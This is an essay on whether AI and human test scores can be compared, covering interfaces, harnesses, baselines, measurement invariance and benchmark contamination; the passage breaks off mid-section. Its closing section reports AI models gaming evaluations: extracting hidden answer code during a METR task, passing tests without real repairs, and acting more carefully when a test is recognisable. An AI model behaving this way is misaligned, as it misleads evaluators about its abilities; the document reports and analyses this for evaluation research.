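U(π, M, Θ) = max over θ in Θ of [ lim (τ→∞) Υ(π, M, θ, τ) ]

- π is the test-taker and M is the set of tasks.
- θ (theta) is one configuration of the interface, meaning its pace and the fineness of its signals. Θ is the set of configurations available.
- τ (tau) is the testing time, and the limit is the score that the test approaches as this time grows.
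- Υ is the score on an ordinary test in that configuration. Here it can be any suitable test, not only Legg and Hutter's measure.
- U is the final score, which is the highest across the configurations.

The pace of a test alone can decide who does better on it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe a chimpanzee, Ayumu, who could note where the numerals 1 to 9 were on a screen after seeing them for 60 milliseconds. Many people can't locate even one of them in that time. People need a longer look if the test is meant to measure who can remember nine positions rather than who can take them in fastest.

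The tester gives a task, records the score and decides what to try next. After a poor score, she can make the task easier or change the interface, but she can't tell from the score which one caused the problem. The search gets harder if she doesn't know what the test-taker treats as a reward or which channel it uses to communicate. In the extreme case, she hasn't yet recognised that there is an agent to test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that a test for every possible agent in the physical world, finished in a reasonable time, is only a theoretical idea.

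Stopping the search early tends to underestimate the test-taker, because the tester may not have tried its best interface. A very long search risks overestimating it, because the test-taker may learn from the practice and end up more able than when it started. A tester can avoid this with some programs by resetting them before each trial, which isn't possible with people. Taking the best of many short trials also raises the score through luck.

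The effort spent searching for suitable settings can also be unequal. A company might spend months finding the settings that suit its model, while the people competing against the model all use the same web page. If each side's score is meant to be its best, equal access requires a comparable effort for both.

### The same actions presented in two ways

Changing the interface can have large effects even when the task and the possible actions stay the same. Shi, Pang and Li tested this in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (October 2026) on six language models in simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments.

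In one version, each action was a named tool with labelled fields to fill in, following a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In the other, the model typed commands with text arguments, as in a command-line interface (CLI). To put a mug in a cupboard, for example, a model might fill in one field for the object and another for the place, or type both on a single line. Software converted either reply into the same internal action and carried it out the same way.

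Here are the scores of one model, Qwen3-14B, in two of the settings:

| Setting | Labelled tools (MCP) | Typed commands (CLI) |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 20.1 | 56.7 |
| Online shopping | 64.4 | 59.5 |

Neither interface was better for this model overall. Under Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's rule, the model would get credit for scoring 56.7 on household tasks and 64.4 on shopping. A tester who used only one interface would have underestimated it on at least one of these two kinds of task.

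The model sometimes chose a suitable action and filled in the fields wrongly. The interface also affected which actions it chose. With labelled tools, Qwen3-14B's valid replies in the shopping task shifted by six percentage points towards clicking and away from searching. Shi and colleagues compared 2,004 pairs of runs that began in the same way, and 94.3% of the pairs diverged in more than wording. An early difference changes the model's next input, so its later choices may differ too.

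Shi and colleagues also tried a remedy. The model first commits to an action, and if it then expresses that action badly, it gets one chance to correct the expression without changing the choice. This raised the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six combinations of setting and interface, by up to 9.0 points. The method can fix errors in how the model expresses its choice, but it can't help if the way the interface presents the task led the model to choose a different action.

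### What people and models get in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 allows a direct comparison because people and models play the same games. There are 135 games, 25 public and the rest private, and each has a series of levels, starting with an easy one. The designers tried to remove several obstacles unrelated to reasoning. The games contain no letters, digits or cultural symbols (such as green for "go"), and they wait for the player to move, so quick reflexes don't help.

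ARC Prize Foundation deliberately leaves out instructions because it wants to measure how players explore, build a model of how the game works, set goals and plan. Telling players the goal would do part of this for them. In most tests missing instructions are a barrier to access, but here working without them is part of what the test measures.

For each level a player completes, the score is:

level score = (h / a)²

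- h is the human baseline, a number of actions.
- a is the number of actions the player took.

The foundation sets the baseline, h, at the median number of actions used by people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The maximum score for a level is 115%, and later levels count for more.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that members of the public without special training took the test in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. Each had one attempt at a game. They got the same opening prompt as the models and the same information about which actions were available. ARC Prize concludes that neither side had an advantage in information. This may be true of the games themselves, but the experiment with labelled tools and typed commands showed that equal information doesn't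 guarantee equal access. In ARC-AGI-3, people saw a coloured display, while the models received each frame as text.

People also attempted about nine games in a session, so by the last one they were used to the controls and the general style of the puzzles. A model keeps its notes for only one game, although it has the benefit of its training. A person with 90 minutes and a bonus for each game solved has a reason to press a button and see what happens rather than work out the move. Counting only actions therefore favours players who can take their time, including models, which have no session limit.

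### The people missing from the human baseline

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people, usually out of about ten, completed each one. That doesn't show that a typical person can solve them all. In the published results for the 25 public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (about 42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the twelve who tried another did.

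momom2, writing on a forum, objects that the baseline leaves out everyone who failed. Other tests do this differently. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a way of giving models visual input, also uses a set of games called AI GameStore, where the human reference is the median score of everyone who played. On ARC-AGI-3's own scale, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A model with 60% could then be ahead of the average tester while appearing to be well short of "human" performance.

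But the low human figures don't show that the players who failed lacked the ability. The foundation let people play for 20 minutes before prompting them to finish, and for 30 minutes at most, yet half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. Many players apparently gave up early, and some of them might have succeeded if they had kept trying. Each solved game earned them only $5 on top of a fee of over $100, and they could move on to an easier game.

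The people who persisted to the end of a hard level are a reasonable baseline for how efficiently someone can learn it. The completion rate is more useful for predicting what a randomly chosen person would do in the same room for the same pay. Anyone who claims that a model has reached "human level" should specify whether it matched the learning efficiency of those who finished or the completion rate.

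### One model with two harnesses

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In a paper the following month, the foundation argued that the test's format was not the obstacle. On a variant of one public game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. The foundation inferred that models could read the frames, and that specially engineered harnesses work on some games without making a model more capable in general. It therefore decided not to use a harness for official scores.

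The first inference is doubtful because the Duke harness let the model write and run Python code to retrieve and transform earlier frames, and this code may have made up for a weakness in reading them. Banwait disagrees with the foundation and thinks perception matters more than planning in these games, but the trial in which an image helped Gemini was too small to establish this.

Testing a model without a harness was not really possible, because some software still had to send the frames and determine how much of the past the model could see. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that this software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded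 175,000 characters.

OpenAI changed two settings, keeping the model's private reasoning and using *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but the foundation's own tests soon pointed to an improvement too.

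In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for a newer model with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the company designed for its model, which for Astra meant preserved reasoning and compaction. These are some of the scores on the semi-private games, where "reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

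| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. It also corrects TNW's previously published comparison of Astra's 99.9% with an earlier score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra used the adapter and Sol did not, so the difference doesn't measure progress between the two models.

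With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. This is strong evidence that models can solve such games without trying far more moves than people. ARC Prize had expected models to remain less efficient than people.

The gap between harnesses persists in newer models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report from December, gives these figures:

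| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Astra leads Argon by about 20 points in the first column but by 2.5 in the second, so the choice of harness can affect how models compare with one another as well as with people. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest Standard score in the report, 81.2%.

### Does the harness belong to the test or the test-taker?

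One can argue that the adapter is part of the test-taker. A person playing the games remembers her thinking from one move to the next, and the adapter gives a model something similar by preserving conclusions it has already reached. It adds no information about the game, so it meets Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's condition. OpenAI says that its models train with retained reasoning and use it in its ordinary products. A test without retained reasoning therefore examines a system nobody would normally use, much as an exam without reading glasses tests the historian in a condition she would normally avoid.

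The opposing argument is that the harness is part of the test and should therefore be the same for everyone. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and it believes a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. If every company supplies its own memory system, a higher score may reflect better engineering around the model. The adapter may also be unfair to people. They had no scratch pad, and a stored record of past reasoning may be much more reliable than human memory. In that respect the adapter is more like a notebook, which might have helped people as well.

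As with extra time, the answer depends on what the test is meant to measure. The foundation's four abilities don't include remembering one's own reasoning, although a player needs some memory to use any of them. If the test is meant to measure only those four, preserving the model's reasoning is closer to giving a blind candidate the test in Braille than to giving her the answers, and the adapter score is the better estimate of what Astra can do. If the tester also wants to know whether a model can decide what to write down and then work from those notes, the Standard score is more informative. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which is sensible as long as readers keep track of which is which.

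Other harnesses give more help than a memory. ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict how the patrols would move. The route-finding program does some of the planning, which is one of the abilities under test, so ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Still, Astra had to understand the maze to write that program. A person who wrote such a program on a laptop would deserve some credit for it, but not for planning each route in her head. If engineers had built a strategy for the game into the harness instead, they would deserve part of the credit.

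Neither harness puts a model in quite the same position as a person. The adapter may give it a better memory than a person has, while the Standard harness makes it rely on notes, which people don't have to do. A tester could measure how much these differences matter by changing the conditions for people. One group could play with a notebook and a full record of their past moves. Another could play as a relay, in which a new person makes each move after reading only the notes that previous players chose to keep. If the relay did much worse than individual players of similar ability, the tester would have good reason to attribute some of the points that Astra lost on the Standard harness to its reliance on notes.

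## Whether the same score means the same thing for a person and a machine

Even when an interface gives a person and a model an equal chance, it can be a mistake to draw the same conclusion from the same score. A tourist who has memorised two hundred Spanish phrases and a student in her second year of Spanish might both get 70% on a quiz about ordering food and asking for directions. Neither had trouble with the format, but only the student could also argue with a landlord in Spanish. A tester who takes 70% to mean that someone can get by in Spanish would be right about the student but wrong about the tourist.

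### Measurement invariance

Psychologists who compare groups of people have a precise condition for equal meaning. *Measurement invariance* holds if test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(X = x | θ, g) = P(X = x | θ), for every x, θ and g

- X is the test-taker's response to a question, and x is a particular response, such as the right answer.
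- θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability. (In the previous section it stood for a setting of the interface.)
- g is the group, such as people or language models.
- P is a probability, and the vertical line means "given".

If a test is invariant, then once you know someone's ability, knowing which group they belong to doesn't help you predict their answers. Groups can still have different average scores, because a school with more able pupils will do better on an invariant test.

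The simplest formula that links ability to answers is the one-parameter logistic model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here b is the difficulty of the question, on the same scale as ability, and e is about 2.718. A person of ability 0 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and the chance rises the further ability exceeds difficulty.

Now take a model whose ability is also 0, but whose training text happened to include many similar questions. If this lowers the difficulty to −2 for the model, its chance of success is 88%. A tester who knows only the difficulty for people will work backwards from 88% and conclude that the model has an ability of 2. The error comes out when she sets a harder question that is new to everyone:

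| Question | Person of ability 0 | The model's real chance | What the tester expects of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 0 for people, −2 for the model | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| Difficulty 1 for both | 27% | 27% | 73% |

An obstacle in the interface instead makes a tester underestimate the machine. Grid puzzles shown as pictures were harder for o3 than for people, so a tester who used difficulties measured on people would have rated its ability too low. Questions can also vary in difficulty between groups of people. A sum about cricket scores is harder for a child who has never seen cricket, even if she is good at arithmetic.

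### Looking for questions that favour one group

Psychologists can't observe ability directly, so they match people on the rest of the test. Suppose 100 pupils from each of two districts got 18 of the other 29 questions right. If 70 of the first group but only 40 of the second answer the cricket question correctly, something other than general mathematical ability is probably affecting the answers. The psychologists repeat the comparison at other score levels, and if the gap persists, they say the question shows *differential item functioning*. Someone then has to read the question and find the cause. If the second district hasn't taught averages, the difference reflects a real gap in the pupils' mathematics, and the question may be fair.

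The method can't detect an advantage that applies equally to every question. In the formula, only the difference between θ and b matters, so lowering every difficulty by 2 has the same effect as raising ability by 2. If a model has already seen questions very similar to all thirty on the exam, none of them will stand out, and the model will look more able than it is. No analysis of that exam alone can reveal the problem, so the tester needs questions from another source.

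The method also needs many separate test-takers. Thousands of pupils make largely independent mistakes, but five models from one company may share much of their training text, and a question that is familiar to one is probably familiar to all five. Running a single model a hundred times doesn't help either, because that is closer to retesting one person than to testing a hundred people. With so little independent evidence, the tester can't easily separate a biased question from a quirk of one family of models. (A hundred pupils who all had the same teacher would pose a milder version of this problem.)

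IQ was originally the ratio of a child's mental age to actual age, but it now places a person relative to a human population whose average is set at 100. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, points out a problem with proposals for a machine IQ: machines don't form a species or a homogeneous sample, so nobody can say which of them should make up the average. Any average would also soon go out of date, as Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* when they reject populations of models as a reference.

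### The case against giving machines human tests

José Hernández-Orallo, who co-designed the universal test, thinks that human tests aren't suitable for measuring AI directly. He and Dowe took this position earlier, in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012), when a researcher named Detterman challenged the field to evaluate its systems more seriously. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter in an OECD volume on skills, Hernández-Orallo gives six reasons. The first is that psychologists design a test for a particular population, and human tests lack measurement invariance beyond it, even when the test is for adults and the people taking it are children. Psychologists have separate versions for children because adult tests take certain knowledge and skills for granted, and a six-year-old's low mark on an adult vocabulary test mostly reflects her age.

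Two of his other reasons are much weaker now. He wrote that many AI systems are components rather than agents, and that when AI "solves" two tests, a different system usually solves each one. A general-purpose language model can now attempt dozens of different tests by itself. He also says that developers can build a system for a particular test, that human and machine abilities only partly overlap, and that people and machines use very different resources, including human labour that nobody counts. This last difference matters most if the tester wants to compare efficiency rather than skill.

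Hernández-Orallo's evidence includes science exams for American fourth-graders, aged nine or ten. In 2016 no AI system came close to passing a full exam. Three years later some systems did well, but he says small changes to the questions still led them to give wrong answers, and nobody could compare them with a child who had the same mark.

A short psychological test is particularly hard to transfer from people to machines. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says Sally will look for it in the basket has grasped that people can hold false beliefs, a developmental milestone that psychologists use the test to detect. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) object to treating a pass as proof that a model understands other minds in general. They cite a review that found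 220 tasks and measures of this understanding, and note that models have probably read the Sally-Anne story and its answer.

### Whether models misunderstand things as people do

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why a few questions can be enough to test a person's understanding of a concept but not a machine's. An examiner can't ask about every possible use of a concept, but people tend to misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways, so a good exam only has to rule those out.

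Take the haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Imagine that people only ever make two mistakes about it. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three-line poem will do. We can add a strange rule that no person would hold but a machine might:

| Is this a haiku? | Correct rule | "5-8-5" | "Any three lines" | "5-7-5, unless it mentions a train" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
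| 5-7-5 poem about a frog | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5-8-5 poem about a frog | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5-7-5 poem about a train | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The second poem is enough to test people, because any person who rejects it must have the correct rule. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions with this property a *keystone*. The machine with the strange rule also rejects the second poem, but it gets the third one wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this combination of passing the keystone and failing another question *potemkin understanding*, after the fake Potemkin villages.

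In their notation, an interpretation f labels each possible example 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people may have, and F_l is the set that language models may have. A keystone S satisfies this condition:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a keystone is a valid test for models if F_l = F_h, meaning that models can misunderstand the concept only in the ways people can. They also say that human exams are valid *only* if this is so, which is too strong. An exam would still work for a machine with its own peculiar misunderstandings, as long as each one led to a wrong answer somewhere in S. The haiku test would also catch the strange rule if the train poem were added. Choosing such questions is difficult because an examiner knows from experience which mistakes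 pupils make, but has much less idea which to expect from a model.

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, and then had to use the concepts they had defined:

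| Task after a correct definition | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 27% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row has two different figures because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so a doubled rate of 1 means no better than chance. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme.

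These results are good evidence that a definition from one of these models was a poor guide to whether the model could use the concept. They are weaker evidence that people are different, because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't set people the same tasks. Instead, the researchers judged from examples that someone who understood the concept would not make such errors. That seems right for the rhyme, but many students who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one in iambic pentameter.

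Pupils can recite definitions too, so a definition may be too easy a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues checked this by also requiring correct answers about several examples before they counted a model as having passed. Models that met this stricter standard did only modestly better on ten further questions, so an easy keystone doesn't fully explain their errors.

Their other procedure needs no human marker. They took exam-style questions that a model had answered correctly and had the model write five related questions for each. The model then answered its own questions, sometimes with a deliberate mistake, and marked the answers in a separate conversation. In one example, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins and wrote a new one whose correct answer was third cousins. It gave that answer and then marked it wrong. Across nine models, the marks were wrong or inconsistent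 with the answers about 31% of the time. They double this figure and report a rate of 0.62.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound, because a model may fail to detect a wrong answer that it gave by accident. But the procedure also counts careless slips as misunderstandings. A person who rereads her sums and finds an error has shown that she understands arithmetic, yet this procedure would count the error against her. To use the figure as evidence that models misunderstand in an inhuman way, we would need to know how often people contradict themselves on the same task.

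### When people disagree with the answer key

A score also loses its meaning if the official answers are doubtful. Ying and colleagues sampled 30 items from each of nine AI benchmarks, mostly on subjective matters such as irony, morality and social behaviour, and collected 2,685 responses from 117 people. Participants rated each option from 0 to 100 instead of picking one, and said how confident they were. On average, their responses agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time.

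| Benchmark | Agreement with the official answer |
|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 88% |
| Irony | 73% |
| Dark humour | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 72% |
| Everyday social situations | 68% |
| Supportive or unsupportive remarks | 45% |

On the last of these, someone who tossed a coin would agree with the answer key 50% of the time. The key labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average.

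A model that scored 90% on this benchmark would have matched the answer key twice as often as people did, but it wouldn't necessarily understand supportive remarks twice as well. It might have learned the conventions of whoever wrote the key, and a model that agreed with ordinary people would score lower.

Ying and colleagues chose these benchmarks because they cover subjective topics, so the results don't show that answer keys for mathematics or programming tests are equally unreliable. They also don't show that most people reject 30% of the answers, since a minority may disagree with an answer that most accept. People often gave middling ratings with high confidence, so many of these ratings were deliberate judgements that a yes-or-no answer key can't record.

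For such subjects, Ying and colleagues recommend comparing a model with the whole spread of human answers. They distinguish *human-level* performance, which means getting as many answers right as people do, from *human-like* performance, which includes similar errors and doubts. A calculator is at least human-level at long division but not at all human-like. A test of ability needs a sound answer key, since a model shouldn't have to copy human errors to score well. But a model that never makes people's mistakes is a bad substitute for them in a survey.

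### A test without human questions

Hernández-Orallo recommends that new tests use an "intrinsic" scale, one that doesn't depend on who takes the test. Scores on existing benchmarks aren't in common units, so it makes no sense to average 90% on recognising images, 72% on working out what pronouns refer to and 570 points in *Pac-Man*. If testers need to compare a system with people, he says, they should use the whole range of human scores, because the human average is a misleading threshold.

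The universal test was an attempt at an intrinsic scale, since it grades environments by their complexity rather than by how many people fail in them. For the first trial on both people and software, Insa Cabrera used a simplified version in which the test-taker moves between a few connected cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, move in a repeating pattern. Good leaves a positive reward in its cell and Evil leaves a negative one, so the test-taker does best by working out where Good will go next. The score is the average reward per turn, between −1 and 1.

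People and the program had separate interfaces:

| | People | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Cells and characters | Coloured squares with neutral symbols | A copy of the data, coded as strings such as 101\|000\|010 |
| Rewards | A green circle with an upward arrow, a red one with a downward arrow, or a grey one | A number between −1 and 1 |
| Moves | Clicking on a cell | Choosing an action |

Insa Cabrera avoided symbols such as a skull for Evil, because people, unlike the program, would have recognised their meaning. He also hid people's running totals, since a bad total might discourage one person and motivate another.

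The program was Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. In an eight-cell environment without people, it averaged about 0.625 over 10,000 turns. That score is plausible for a simple learner, since an agent that moved at random averaged 0, one that followed Good averaged about 0.5, and one that could see Good's next move averaged about 0.83.

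The comparison with people was a harder check, because Insa Cabrera wanted to know whether the gap between people's scores and the program's would match the gap in intelligence that everyone expects. Psychologists check new tests in a similar way. A reading test that gave six-year-olds the same scores as adults would be a bad test, whatever the theory behind it. Such a check can expose a faulty scale but can't prove one right, because it relies on what the tester already believes about the groups.

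The trial did not validate the scale. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011), which reports the trial, says the results raise "many questions", including whether testers should draw environments from a universal distribution at all.

Equal scores on this test could also mean different things. A person has years of experience chasing things and spotting patterns, while Q-learning starts with an empty table. But before the trial without people, Insa Cabrera tried 400 combinations of settings for the program, each in 1,000 sessions, and kept the best. A person who had practised that much would no longer be showing how well she copes with something new.

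### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Hernández-Orallo and others have since developed a different kind of intrinsic scale, called ADeLe. They rate each question by how much of each ability it requires, rather than calculating difficulty from the complexity of an environment. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, with levels from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven are abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, and five are fields of knowledge. The Sally-Anne story might be level 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which As are Bs and which Bs are Cs might be level 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for modelling other minds.

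The last two demands, *volume* and *atypicality*, make a question harder or easier without changing the ability it tests. Ten easy sums marked as a single question have more volume than one sum and are harder to get entirely right, but they need no better grasp of arithmetic. Atypicality is how unusual a question is. A familiar question gets a low rating because a model may have memorised it. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess, since a test-taker can get a multiple-choice question right by luck.

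Zhou and colleagues used a language model to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and checked its ratings against human ratings. They then tested 15 language models, and estimated each model's level on an ability by plotting how its success falls as questions demand more of that ability. The estimate does not depend on any other model's results, so it avoids the problem of choosing a population.

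A tester can then compare a model's abilities with a task's demands. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because its second ability is only 2 and the task needs 4. A tester can't make this prediction from an average score. DeepSeek-R1 got 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but nobody can tell from that figure alone which questions it would get wrong.

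Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from the demand ratings whether a model would answer a given question correctly. It did better than programs that used the question's text, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were new to it. This is good evidence for the scales, because arbitrary labels would be unlikely to help with unfamiliar tasks.

All 15 test-takers were language models, so the result isn't yet evidence that a profile means the same thing for a person and a machine. A direct check would be to estimate profiles for people and models from the same questions, find a person and a model with matching profiles, and give both new tasks. If such pairs regularly succeeded at the same rates, the same profile would support the same conclusion about both.

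### Whether people are on the same scales

Romero and colleagues have taken a step in this direction by estimating how the whole human population would do at each level. They define the difficulty of a question by the share of the world's people who would get it right:

L = −log_B(p)

- p is that share.
- B is the base of the scale. Each step up in level divides the share by B.
- L is the level. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in a thousand can answer is at level 3.

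Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues began with published results from school assessments, open reasoning tests and a large British health study. They gave a language model each question, a description of the people who had tried it and their success rate. The model then estimated the success rate for the world's population, allowing for factors such as age, schooling and how much people forget after leaving school.

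They tested the method on samples whose success rates they already knew, by having models predict a whole sample's success rate from that of one group within it, such as the women or the younger participants. For ICAR, a set of open reasoning tests, the best model's predictions were off by 3 percentage points on average, while the group's own unadjusted success rates were off by about 7.

The predictions were much worse for TIMSS, an international assessment of school mathematics and science. They were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The unadjusted rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so on this measure the language models did worse than no adjustment. Romero and colleagues found that errors grew with cultural distance, and they acknowledge that language models have Western biases. This is worrying for an estimate of the whole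 world, which requires extrapolating much further than from part of a sample to the rest of it.

Their estimates also suggest that a level doesn't yet mean the same thing on every scale. The original ADeLe scales assumed a base of roughly 10 throughout, but the bases that fitted the human estimates varied widely:

| Demand | Estimated base |
|---|---|
| Volume | 32 |
| Attention | 17 |
| Metacognition (judging one's own knowledge and limits) | 6.7 |
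| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Comprehension | About 1 |

A base of 1 means that people do about as well on questions rated high as on those rated low. A model that moves up a level in attention can therefore answer questions that far fewer people can, while a model that moves up a level in comprehension may be answering questions that people find no harder than those at the level below. Romero and colleagues propose recalibrating the scales and adding harder comprehension questions at the top.

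## Whether a system can meet the test without having the ability

Even a well-calibrated scale will mislead a tester if test-takers can raise their scores by gaming, without getting better at what the test measures. A pupil who gets hold of tomorrow's chemistry paper will score more and know no more chemistry. Gaming doesn't have to be deliberate, since a language model may have read the questions in training only because somebody posted them online. It takes three main forms, all of them familiar from human testing:

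| Form of gaming | A human case | An AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Prior exposure to the questions | A leaked paper, or months of coaching on past papers | The training text includes the questions and their solutions |
| Satisfying the scorer instead of doing the task | A student hands in work that someone else did | A repaired program passes the tests but still has the fault |
| Behaving differently when a test is recognisable | A job applicant claims on a personality questionnaire that he never loses his temper | A model is more careful in a safety test than in ordinary use |

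Block's machine, which stores a reply to every possible remark, would be the extreme case of prior exposure. In real cases the exposure is only partial, so the tester has to estimate how much of a score reflects ability.

### Questions the model has seen before

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source software projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code from before a programmer repaired it. It succeeds if its repair passes a set of hidden tests. AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they released new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company, which had created this version of the test, stopped using it.

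One reason was that the models had been exposed to the problems in training, since the projects are public and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For at least some problems, each could reproduce the original programmer's repair or specific details of the problem word for word. OpenAI compares this to letting students see an exam and its answers in advance. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them.

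The other reason was faulty marking, which made prior exposure to the problems more valuable. Experienced engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix could fail. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an "edit_only" setting, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A better programmer without that information would probably have failed.

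About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the set, are faulty, so an excellent solver with no prior exposure to them might score no higher than about 84%. A score much higher than 84% would have been a reason to suspect exposure. The best models had reached 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best score had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the top model must have passed broken tasks making up at least about a tenth of the set. Human reviewers judged overly lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. A model could pass these with an incomplete repair even if it had seen nothing in advance.

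### Satisfying the scorer

A scorer can observe only signs of an ability, and a test-taker can aim to produce those signs instead of acquiring the ability. Scientific American describes a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which fooled about a third of the judges in a 2014 Turing test by posing as a sarcastic thirteen-year-old from Odessa who never answered a question directly. Judges could attribute evasive answers to the boy's age or manners, so the program needed very little conversational ability to satisfy them.

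Outside help can also satisfy an examiner. Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, normally examined his students in person, but in spring 2026 he set a closed-book take-home midterm because many of them were anxious about classrooms after a shooting on campus. The median mark was 98% (The Brown Daily Herald, 2026). *'Humanity has chosen to become idiots'*, a report for *Fortune* (Gioino, 2026), gives the average as 96, although the exam was harder than usual and earlier classes had averaged between 65 and 80. When the graders put the questions into ChatGPT, it gave a convoluted argument for a result that has a much simpler proof, and the same argument appeared in dozens of the students' papers. The average on the in-person final was 48.

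The fall in the average from 96 on the midterm to 48 on the final isn't an exact measure of AI's contribution, because the exams had different questions and different candidates. Of the 86 students who took the midterm, 27 did not sit the final, and 22 of those had scored 100. Their absence doesn't explain the fall, because even if all 27 had scored 100, the other 59 would still have averaged about 94 on the midterm. Tom's Hardware reports that only two students came within 10% of their midterm mark on the final.

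Other things may have lowered the final marks. The class had grown from the usual thirty or so after news of the take-home exams spread, so it may have been weaker than earlier classes. Some students may also have done badly because they were afraid to be in the room. But neither explains why so many midterm papers contained the same odd argument. For many students, the midterm probably measured what they could produce with ChatGPT.

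METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to decide how to mark similar behaviour when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It counts as cheating any attempt to raise the score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and calculated the time horizon in three ways:

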